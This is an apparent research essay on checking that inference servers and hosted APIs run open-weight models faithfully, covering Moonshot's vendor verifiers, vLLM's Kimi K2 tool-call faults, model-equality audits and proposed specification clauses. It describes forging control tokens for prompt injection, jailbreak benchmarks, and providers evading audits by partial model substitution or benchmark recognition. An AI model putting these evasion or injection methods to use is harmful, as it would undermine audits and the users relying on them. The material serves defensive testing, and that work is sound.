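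If two servers produce the same token ids for a conversation, any remaining difference must come from the weights, the sampling or the calculation. Zhan and colleagues compared vLLM with transformers in this way. Greedy decoding in transformers always gave the same result, so they could attribute the variation between repeated runs to vLLM.

However, matching the reference can be the wrong goal when the text is hostile. Chat Bricks' reference tokenizes the finished prompt, which usually lets users forge control tokens. Yang and colleagues' safer encoder would therefore fail a comparison with that reference on a message that tries to forge one. minja's tests have a similar limit, because ochafik lists protection against prompt injection as a non-goal of the library and notes that there is no standard way to escape special tokens.

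### Moonshot's tests of other providers

After users complained about tool calls, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, created the *K2 Vendor Verifier* to check whether other companies ran its open weights correctly. The verifier sends 4,000 requests to a provider and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own API.

Trigger similarity measures whether the provider's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. It is an F1 score:

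F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of requests on which both models call a tool, FP the number on which only the provider's model does, and FN the number on which only Moonshot's does. For one run on vLLM, the published precision and recall imply that both models called a tool on 1,086 requests, only the vLLM model on 239, and only the model on Moonshot's API on 188. The score is therefore 2,172 / (2,172 + 239 + 188), or 83.57 percent.

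Schema accuracy is the share of the provider's tool calls that match the format the application declared. In the same run, 1,007 of 1,325 calls matched, or 76.0 percent.

A perfect F1 score is unrealistic because the model samples its answers. Moonshot's own API averaged 84 percent across reruns for Kimi K2-0905 and 76 percent for K2 Thinking, so Moonshot accepts scores above 80 and 73 percent respectively. The table shows some results for K2-0905 from November 2025. The vLLM and SGLang rows are for the open-source servers themselves.

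| Provider or server | Tool calls | Schema accuracy (%) | Trigger similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100.00 | reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100.00 | at least 80 |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.00 | at least 80 |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 73.13 | at least 80 |
| Together | 1,266 | 71.96 | at least 80 |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100.00 | 69.52 |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.47 | 50.60 |

The two measures detect different faults. All of Groq's calls were valid, but its model differed too often from Moonshot's in when it called a tool. Together's model matched Moonshot's well enough on when to call a tool, but too many of its calls were invalid. Six entries, including vLLM and SGLang, had schema accuracies between 72 and 76 percent, which suggests a common cause. They may have lacked constrained decoding, which stops the model from generating tokens that would break the declared format. Moonshot recommends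 that providers add it.

A provider's good result with one model may not carry over to another. DeepInfra's schema accuracy was 100 percent for K2-0905 but 86.91 percent for K2 Thinking. K2 Thinking made 3,657 tool calls when served by Chutes, compared with 1,958 on Moonshot's API.

Moonshot later included these tests in a larger suite, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many complaints about poor benchmark scores came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot first enforced a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for thinking mode in its API, but then found large differences between its own API and other providers' APIs. The suite has six benchmarks, counting the parameter check, which a provider must pass before the others run.

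| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Parameter check | whether the API enforces the required sampling settings |
| OCRBench | a quick test of image input |
| MMMU Pro | preparation of varied images |
| AIME 2025 | long answers to mathematics problems, which can expose cache errors and damage from quantization |
| K2VV ToolCall | trigger similarity and schema accuracy |
| SWE-Bench | complete programming tasks |

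Moonshot has released all of these except SWE-Bench. It also gives server developers early access to new models so they can find errors before users do.

### Why Kimi K2 failed on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer used the K2 Vendor Verifier to find several faults. The first run of Kimi K2-0905 on vLLM 0.11.0 produced only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's API. The model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.

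To find the cause, the developer built the prompts outside vLLM with the model's own tokenizer and sent vLLM the finished text. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in the way vLLM applied the template. There were two errors in the prompt and one in the parser:

- **Missing assistant turn:** For security reasons, vLLM passes a template only the options that the tokenizer's code names explicitly. Kimi's code accepted the option that opens the assistant's turn but did not name it, so vLLM dropped it without an error.
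- **Empty messages:** vLLM converted an empty message into a list containing an empty piece of text. The template expected plain text and wrote the list's code into the prompt.
- **Tool-call IDs:** Kimi expects the IDs of earlier calls in a particular format. When the history contained another format, the model sometimes imitated it, and vLLM's parser then discarded the call.

Moonshot's team explicitly named the missing option and made the template handle lists. It also recommended correcting old IDs before they reach the model, as its own API does. The developer proposed changing vLLM to pass standard template options and to make its parser accept IDs with small deviations.

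| Measure | Before the fixes | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid tool calls | 218 | 1,007 |
| Schema accuracy (%) | 87.9 | 76.0 |
| Trigger similarity (%) | at most 33 | 83.57 |

The upper limit is 33 percent because 248 calls could match only a small part of Moonshot's. Schema accuracy fell after the fix even though vLLM produced over four times as many valid calls, so an operator who looked only at this measure would have preferred the broken version.

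Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the application had not declared for the current request. For example, the model sometimes called an image generator that appeared only in the conversation's history. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which limits the model to the declared tools. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. The difference can affect security if an application stops declaring a dangerous tool partway through a conversation but still carries out calls to it.

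In this case, thousands of model responses revealed that something was wrong, but comparing the text of a few prompts was enough to locate most of the problem. The developer recommends checking the token ids when an error is too subtle to find in the text.

### Tests for gpt-oss

OpenAI published a guide to checking implementations of its open gpt-oss models, which use a new prompt format called Harmony. OpenAI warns in *gpt-oss* that getting the models to perform as expected might take some time. The release came with a test suite, which Willison (2025) tried on his laptop with LM Studio. The command in *Running a gpt-oss eval suite against LM Studio on a Mac* runs AIME 2025, so it measures mathematical accuracy.

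*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports that nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss-20b with tools. OpenAI had disclosed neither the tools nor the program that ran them. Mavrin reconstructed the tools and sent messages directly in the Harmony format, because the usual conversion from a chat interface loses information. The model called tools it had learned in training even without tool definitions. Like the Kimi case, this is a reason to test how a server handles calls to undeclared tools.

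Other programs check only whether an interface works. LiteLLM's *CompatCanary* sends fixed requests to test functions such as streaming, tool calls and structured output, and Llama Stack's *Provider Compatibility Matrix* compares such features across six providers. These checks can show that two components both support a feature, which is much weaker than showing that they behave alike.

### Identifying a model from its answers

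A customer of a hosted service usually cannot inspect the prompt or the weights. Researchers have therefore developed tests that use only the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers to the same prompts from a service and from the original weights, then compared them character by character. Their measure of distance is

*D* = *s*(*P*, *P*) + *s*(*Q*, *Q*) − 2*s*(*P*, *Q*)

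Here *P* is the original model, *Q* is the service, and *s* is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. If *P* and *Q* behave alike, answers from different sources match as often as answers from the same source, and *D* is close to zero. The test reports a difference if *D* is larger than chance would explain.

In 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models failed the test, which cost less than a dollar per audit. The outcome depended on the prompts. Fireworks' version of Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on programming tasks and general instructions.

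Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, showed that a dishonest provider could avoid detection by using an 8-bit version of the model for only some of its answers. When 20 percent of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test did no better than chance. Honest providers could fail a test because of differences in their software. Across 100 requests with greedy decoding, none of the services' answers exactly matched those of a local copy of the model.

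Later methods are cheaper or tolerate more variation:

- Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list, such as letters or colours, and compare how often it makes each choice. An audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced.
- Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask about obscure facts on which a model repeats the same answer, right or wrong. They detected all 155 substitutions in their main test, with no false alarms in 16 controls. In a field study, 7 of 28 services gave answers inconsistent with the stated model.
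- *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that measures how surprising each answer is to the original weights. With 200 requests, it detected a 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

API-TAIL's score for an answer is *z* = Σₜ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σₜ*σ*ₜ²), where *s*ₜ is a token's surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability), and *H*ₜ and *σ*ₜ² are the mean and variance of surprise at that position under the original model. The test first chooses a temperature that brings the whole batch's scores as close to zero as possible, which removes much of the effect of an honest provider's settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of the 26 ordinary honest services.

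API-TAIL and KBF are designed to detect a different model, so they treat a different system prompt as legitimate variation. This is a drawback for a security check, because an operator may want to know about a changed prompt. The test by Miao and colleagues is more sensitive to settings, and small changes led to rejections for some models, but a rejection doesn't show whether the cause was a new model, a hidden prompt or something else.

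### What a pass says about hostile inputs

The Moonshot and gpt-oss tests mostly measure accuracy and tool use. In one example from EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an independent version of the Moonshot test with 2,000 of Moonshot's requests, a user chats about a picture while the model has a search tool and a tool for fetching web pages. The correct response is to call neither tool. Nobody in the conversation tries to forge a turn or get harmful help.

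Passing a test that uses only attack-free prompts provides no evidence about some security properties. For example, two servers that differ only in whether an attacker can forge control tokens would score equally well, apart from random variation, because both convert attack-free prompts into the same tokens.

Refusals are a less clear case, because a fault that damages them may also lower accuracy. In the Banterhearts experiment, however, the fault that damaged Llama 3.2 1B's refusals barely lowered its accuracy.

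*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers further evidence from shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that resell access to commercial models. The researchers examined 24 combinations of model and service, and 11 failed an identity test. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on all three services. They then used Gao and colleagues' method to compare its answers through those services with answers from Google's own API.

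| Prompts | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | no difference found | no difference found | no difference found |
| GPQA (science) | different | no difference found | different |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | different | different | different |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | different | different | different |

An auditor who used only the identity test and the mathematics problems would have approved all three services, although their answers to harmful requests differed from Google's. With one jailbreak method, the average harmfulness score was 0.90 on Google's API and about 0.67 on the shadow APIs. For GPT-5 mini with a different method, the score was higher on one shadow API (0.04) than on the official API (0.02).

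These results show that a pass on one set of prompts may not carry over to another. A safety test may not have been the only way to find the problem, because Gemini's accuracy on medical questions also fell from 83.82 to about 37 percent. The mathematics results are weak evidence of equality, since the method missed 18.67 percent of substitutions in a controlled trial.

### What a security suite could add

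Researchers have already published most of the tests that a security suite would need. An operator could add them to an existing accuracy suite.

| Property | Published test | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Messages cannot produce control tokens | the marker variations from the tokenizer audits, in user messages and tool results | no control token comes from message text |
| The model refuses as often as before | HarmBench or JailbreakBench, plus WildJailbreak's harmless requests | both refusal rates stay within a margin set in advance |
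| Injected instructions work no more often | InjecAgent and AgentDojo | the attack success rate rises by less than a set margin |
| The model can call only declared tools | K2 Vendor Verifier | the server blocks every undeclared call |
| The template is the one the developer released | the comparison program by Fogel and colleagues | someone has reviewed every difference |

The control-token test would catch the loss of protection that occurs when an operator moves from Mistral's own tokenizer library to a standard tokenizer. It has to inspect token ids, so it works on the operator's own server but not on most hosted services. The harmless requests are necessary because a server that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

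None of these tests covers the safety of the host machine. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, can find memory errors in template engines and file loaders. The template engine minja has some fuzzing tests, but its developer, ochafik, calls them limited and warns that templates from untrusted sources could exploit bugs.

### Cost, tuning and the choice of reference

It is reasonable to object that the larger tests take too much time and hardware. Moonshot's full suite took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics cards each. Agent benchmarks in a security suite would add to this because each task can involve many model calls. Comparing templates and token ids needs no graphics card, so a project could do it after every update. A refusal test with a useful margin needs hundreds to a few thousand prompts, and the K2 Vendor Verifier already sends 4,000. Human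 review is harder to avoid because automatic graders often misjudge refusals.

Providers could also tune their systems to a known test. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises benchmark questions and sends only those to the genuine model. Public collections of harmful requests would be just as easy to recognise. Moonshot has published only half of its tool-call requests, but a provider sees the others when Moonshot tests it. Fang and colleagues generate new questions that resemble ordinary ones, but acknowledge that this fails against a provider that recognises every question. A security suite would also need new harmful requests, and checking that they are as difficult as the old ones takes work.

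Another way to address cheating is trusted hardware, which can prove to a customer which software and weights a provider is running. In a test by Cai and colleagues, it reduced throughput by less than 3 percent with 64 simultaneous requests. But the provider has to offer it, and the proof doesn't show whether the approved software is secure.

This objection hardly applies to operators who test their own servers, because they have no reason to deceive themselves. Tuning to the test can even be useful to them. When the developers changed Kimi's template to pass Moonshot's test, they fixed real errors. The danger is a narrow fix, such as a filter that blocks only the exact marker spellings in the test.

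The lack of a trusted reference is harder to resolve. Moonshot's API corrects tool-call IDs and runs the Enforcer, so a provider can run the published weights correctly and still do worse than Moonshot's API. A user reported in *Errors in chat template compared to spec* that the template in OpenAI's gpt-oss repository differs from OpenAI's description of the format. The API-TAIL researchers found that one model developer's own service applied a penalty that discourages repetition. The service would have failed their test if they had not included such penalties among the accepted settings.

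Some security tests don't need a reference system for comparison. For example, a message should never produce a control token, even if the developer's own software allows it. Refusal rates have no fixed standard, so the operator has to choose what to compare them with. For a planned swap, the most practical choice is the server already in use, with its files and settings saved so that the operator can run it again. This comparison can detect a change in refusals, but it can miss a faulty template that both servers share.

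## Could a specification state these properties?

A written specification could help to reveal a fault that two servers share, because it would give every server the same rule to meet. Several documents already cover parts of the path from messages to tokens:

- ggml's *gguf.md* specifies the GGUF file format.
- Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* is a guide for people who write templates.
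- OpenAI's *encoding.rs* is the code that builds prompts in the Harmony format for gpt-oss.
- Open Responses' *Specification* defines a shared interface between applications and model servers.

The table compares how they handle two situations that matter for security.

| Document | A message contains the written form of a control token | The server cannot run the model's template |
|---|---|---|
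| GGUF specification | no rule | no rule |
| Hugging Face's guide | no rule | advice to template authors, no rule for servers |
| Harmony code, version 0.0.3 | the text becomes ordinary tokens | does not arise, because the code uses no template |
| Open Responses | no rule | no rule |

### What the documents leave open

The GGUF specification defines byte encoding much more precisely than prompting. It treats a true-or-false value other than 0 or 1 as a fault in the file or in the program reading it. But its "Prompting" section is still a to-do note, and the chat template is an optional entry with a one-line definition. If an optional entry is missing, the program should "either default or error as appropriate", so a server without a template could comply either by stopping or by substituting ChatML.

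A GGUF file can label tokens as "control" tokens, which lets the server identify the ones to protect, but no rule prevents message text from producing them. The specification also lists no tokenizer entry for the splitting rule, which many Llama 3 files lost in conversion. However, an optional entry can hold a complete copy of Hugging Face's tokenizer file. The format's version number changes only when the file's structure does, so "GGUF version 3" does not identify a particular set of template or tokenizer rules.

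Hugging Face's guide tells template authors to match the training format exactly, but says templates don't enforce a particular interface "for anything, really". To help templates run outside Python, it recommends avoiding Python's own methods and constants and writing structured values as JSON. This advice makes failures less likely but doesn't specify what a server should do when one happens. The guide also leaves it unclear how the list of tools is represented when an application supplies none. It may be "None or undefined", which minja treats as the same value but Jinja2 distinguishes.

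The guide also advises developers to register new control markers as special tokens so the tokenizer never splits them. This protects the markers that the template inserts. Neither this guide nor Hugging Face's main page on chat templates mentions what should happen when a user types one of them.

OpenAI's code handles this case with two functions. One encodes message text as ordinary tokens, and the other looks up the control token for each marker and reports an error unless the marker corresponds to exactly one token. The code also defines markers for the start and end of untrusted text, but the functions that render messages never write them.

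OpenAI recommends that anyone serving gpt-oss use this library. Some projects do, including vllm-mlx, whose *harmony_render* skips the Jinja template and passes the conversation to the library. The audit by Yang and colleagues showed that a server that runs the template with a standard tokenizer lacks this protection by default.

### An interface standard with some security rules

Open Responses, a standard based on OpenAI's Responses API, appeared in January 2026. Willison (2026) called it the standardisation effort he had most wanted for language models. Its listed backers include OpenAI, NVIDIA, Hugging Face, vLLM, Ollama and LM Studio. The standard covers the messages that enter and leave a server, but it doesn't specify how each server turns a conversation into tokens.

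Two of its rules are still useful for security. An application can show the model a long list of tools but allow only some of them in the current request, and the server must then reject or suppress calls to any others. A server that followed this rule would have blocked Kimi K2's calls to an image generator that appeared only in the conversation's history, provided the application had sent a list of allowed tools.

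The other rule concerns conversations too long for the model. If the application has turned truncation off, the server must return an error "instead of silently dropping content". In automatic mode, the server may remove earlier messages, and the standard recommends, but does not require, keeping the system message. An operator who puts safety instructions in the system message would therefore have good reason to turn truncation off.

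However, the standard's tests don't check either rule. Open Responses' *Acceptance Tests* lists 17 tests, most of which check the format of responses, streaming or the state of a connection. One test declares a tool and checks that the model calls it, but none checks that the server blocks a forbidden call, so a server could pass all 17 while ignoring the list of allowed tools. Willison considered the existing tests a subset of the comprehensive conformance suite he wanted, which would work with any programming language.

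The tests can still catch accidental changes. OGX, a project that offers an OpenAI-compatible interface, runs the whole suite on every proposed code change and blocks changes that fail. Its reported score of 6 out of 6 dates from when the suite was much smaller, so a claim of compliance needs to include the version of the tests.

### A clause that holds by construction

Yang and colleagues argue that forged control tokens are the one part of prompt injection that allows a guarantee. A specification could state it like this:

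> *This illustration is not taken from any standard.* The developer publishes a list of the model's control tokens. The server must encode all text from users, tools and applications with an encoder that cannot output any token on that list.

A reviewer can check this clause by reading the code that encodes messages. Tests with hostile text would help find mistakes, but the guarantee comes from the encoder's design.

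The difficult part is defining which text the clause covers, because a message has fields besides its content. In a Hugging Face thread about the gpt-oss template, OpenAI replied that an application can produce one particular control token by writing its marker in the content-type field. But version 0.0.3 of the Harmony code encodes that field as ordinary text, including any marker. If another version does convert the marker, an attacker could produce the control token through any application that copies untrusted text into the field.

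Role names cause a similar problem. Hugging Face's guide allows any string as a role, but input marking in llama.cpp can break templates that build markers from role names. The specification could require the server to accept only a fixed list of roles. Templates could then safely build markers from role names.

The clause also has to apply to the whole server, not just the template engine. *hf_chat_template*, a Rust template library, returns the prompt as text and deliberately leaves tokenization to the program that calls it. The returned text no longer shows whether the template or a user wrote a marker, so the library could not meet the clause alone, however accurately it runs templates.

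### A clause that a test can check exactly

Whether a server builds the intended prompt is a question with a yes-or-no answer for any given conversation. A clause about this could also cover templates that fail:

> *This is an illustration, not taken from any standard.* For every conversation in the published test set, the server must produce the listed token ids when given the stated options and date. If it cannot run the model's template, it must return an error and must not use another template.

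The clause mentions the date because Hugging Face lets templates insert the current date. Without a fixed date, a correct server could pass one day and fail the next. The developer would also have to use an encoder that meets the first clause to produce the expected ids for hostile messages, or the two clauses would contradict each other.

Publishing the ids as data would help when a written description and the code disagree. In the gpt-oss thread, a Hugging Face maintainer said the template followed the output of OpenAI's library "rather than the spec", because the format was still changing during development. Another user noted that the template and OpenAI's guide used different markers to end earlier answers. OpenAI replied that the guide was wrong and the library was right. A server developer who followed the guide would have built the wrong prompt. The specification should therefore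 state which source takes precedence.

The expected ids should also come with tests of independently written programs. OpenAI's library has matching test suites in Rust and Python, but the Python version calls the same Rust code to build prompts. Agreement between the suites therefore shows that the connection between the languages works, but provides little evidence about a server that implements Harmony separately.

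### A clause that a test can only estimate

No finite test can establish a model's exact refusal rate, so a clause about refusals needs a margin and a statistical method:

> *This example requirement is an illustration and is not taken from any standard.* The operator tests the old and new servers on the same set of at least 1,000 harmful requests, using the stated sampling settings and grading method. The 90 percent confidence interval for the change in refusal rate must lie between −3 and +3 percentage points. The same limits apply to a set of harmless requests.

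Let *b* be the number of requests that only the old server refuses, *c* the number that only the new server refuses, and *n* the total. The refusal rate then falls by *d* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and the interval is approximately

*d* ± 1.645 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Suppose *n* is 1,000, *b* is 50 and *c* is 30. The refusal rate falls by 2 points, but the interval for the fall runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the new server fails. With 3,000 requests and the same proportions, the interval would run from 1.2 to 2.8 points and the server would pass. A clause that only required the measured change to stay below 3 points would have passed the server in both tests, even though the smaller test does not rule out a larger drop.

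The test settings matter as much as the scoring formula. Moonshot AI publishes a temperature, a top-p value and a maximum answer length with each reference score for the Kimi API. For example, its score of 98.4 percent on AIME 2025 was measured with a limit of 98,304 tokens per answer. A refusal test needs the same details, because a low token limit could cut off a reasoning model before it refuses or complies.

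A clause like this limits how much a swap may change refusals, but it cannot make the model safe. The refusal rate before the swap depends largely on the weights, so if a server specification set a fixed rate, some models would fail it on every server. The operator has to decide the minimum acceptable rate for the model separately.

### Recording what is running

An operator can apply these clauses after a change only if someone notices it. A component inventory, which lists a system's parts and their versions, would help. GGUF files can already contain part of one. According to ggml, optional entries can record who quantized the model, which repository it came from, and the name, developer and version of each parent model.

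None of the standard entries records where the template came from or contains its hash. Whoever makes the file also fills in the entries, so a file with a tampered template can correctly name Google or Alibaba as the developer of the original model. Adding a hash of the template to the file would not solve this, because an attacker could replace both. The developer would have to sign the hash or publish it elsewhere.

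General software inventory formats such as CycloneDX and SPDX can list files with their hashes. That works well for a template in a separate file. But a hash of a GGUF file covers the weights and the template together, so it changes with every quantized version even when the template stays the same. The inventory would need a separate entry for the template's text.

A model file also can't describe the installation that runs it. The findings on silent changes suggest recording at least the following:

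- the server's version and start-up options, including the tool-call parser
- the template engine and the text of the template it actually runs
- the tokenizer's version and its setting for special tokens
- the default sampling settings and reasoning mode
- the precision of the weights and of the key-value cache
- the number of experts per token, for models that use them

A specification could use this list to set which tests each update requires, instead of requiring every test after every update. If only the template engine changes, the operator can compare token ids first. If they all match on a broad test set, the new engine has probably not changed refusals. A change in cache precision leaves the ids the same, so it needs a refusal test straight away.

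### The objections

Hugging Face gave two reasons for introducing chat templates in October 2023 instead of choosing a single standard format. It was "too late" for a standard because developers had already trained several important models with different formats, and a fixed format would also prevent developers from trying new ideas. Hugging Face had considered a simpler system in which developers specify only the text before and after each role's messages, but several models would have needed awkward workarounds.

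These are good reasons not to require one format for all models, but weaker reasons to reject the clauses above, which let each developer choose the markers and the template. The developer would have to publish a list of control tokens and a set of expected ids with each new model family, and update the ids whenever the template changes. For a model like Gemma 4, whose template changed several times after release, that would mean repeated updates. But without the published list and ids, every server project has to work out the correct prompt for itself. Hugging Face's announcement also supports explicit rules. It describes using the wrong format as an "especially dangerous issue" because no error appears.

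Strict rules could also block legitimate uses. Security researchers need to forge turns to test defences, and some developers build complete prompts with real control tokens. A server could offer both groups a separate interface that accepts token ids, but the operator would have to limit it to trusted callers, because the encoder's guarantee doesn't cover ids that a caller supplies directly.

A standard can also favour the company whose design it adopts. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* points out that competitors would have to adapt to OpenAI's approach if Open Responses succeeds. A proposal that made every developer adopt Harmony would raise the same concern. The concern applies less to a rule about encoders, which any format with control tokens can follow.

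Operators may also overestimate how much security compliance provides. A server can meet the first clause and still become easier to attack in some ways, as Yang and colleagues found with forged system turns, so the clause should accompany an injection test rather than replace it. It is still the easiest of the three clauses to justify, because the safer encoder left ordinary prompts unchanged in their tests.

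Developers could begin without a standards body, because the GGUF specification lets any community add its own entries under its own name. Widely used entries can later become standard. A model developer could use such an entry to point to a signed list of control tokens, expected ids and the template's hash. Servers that don't recognise the entry could ignore it, so existing installations would keep working.
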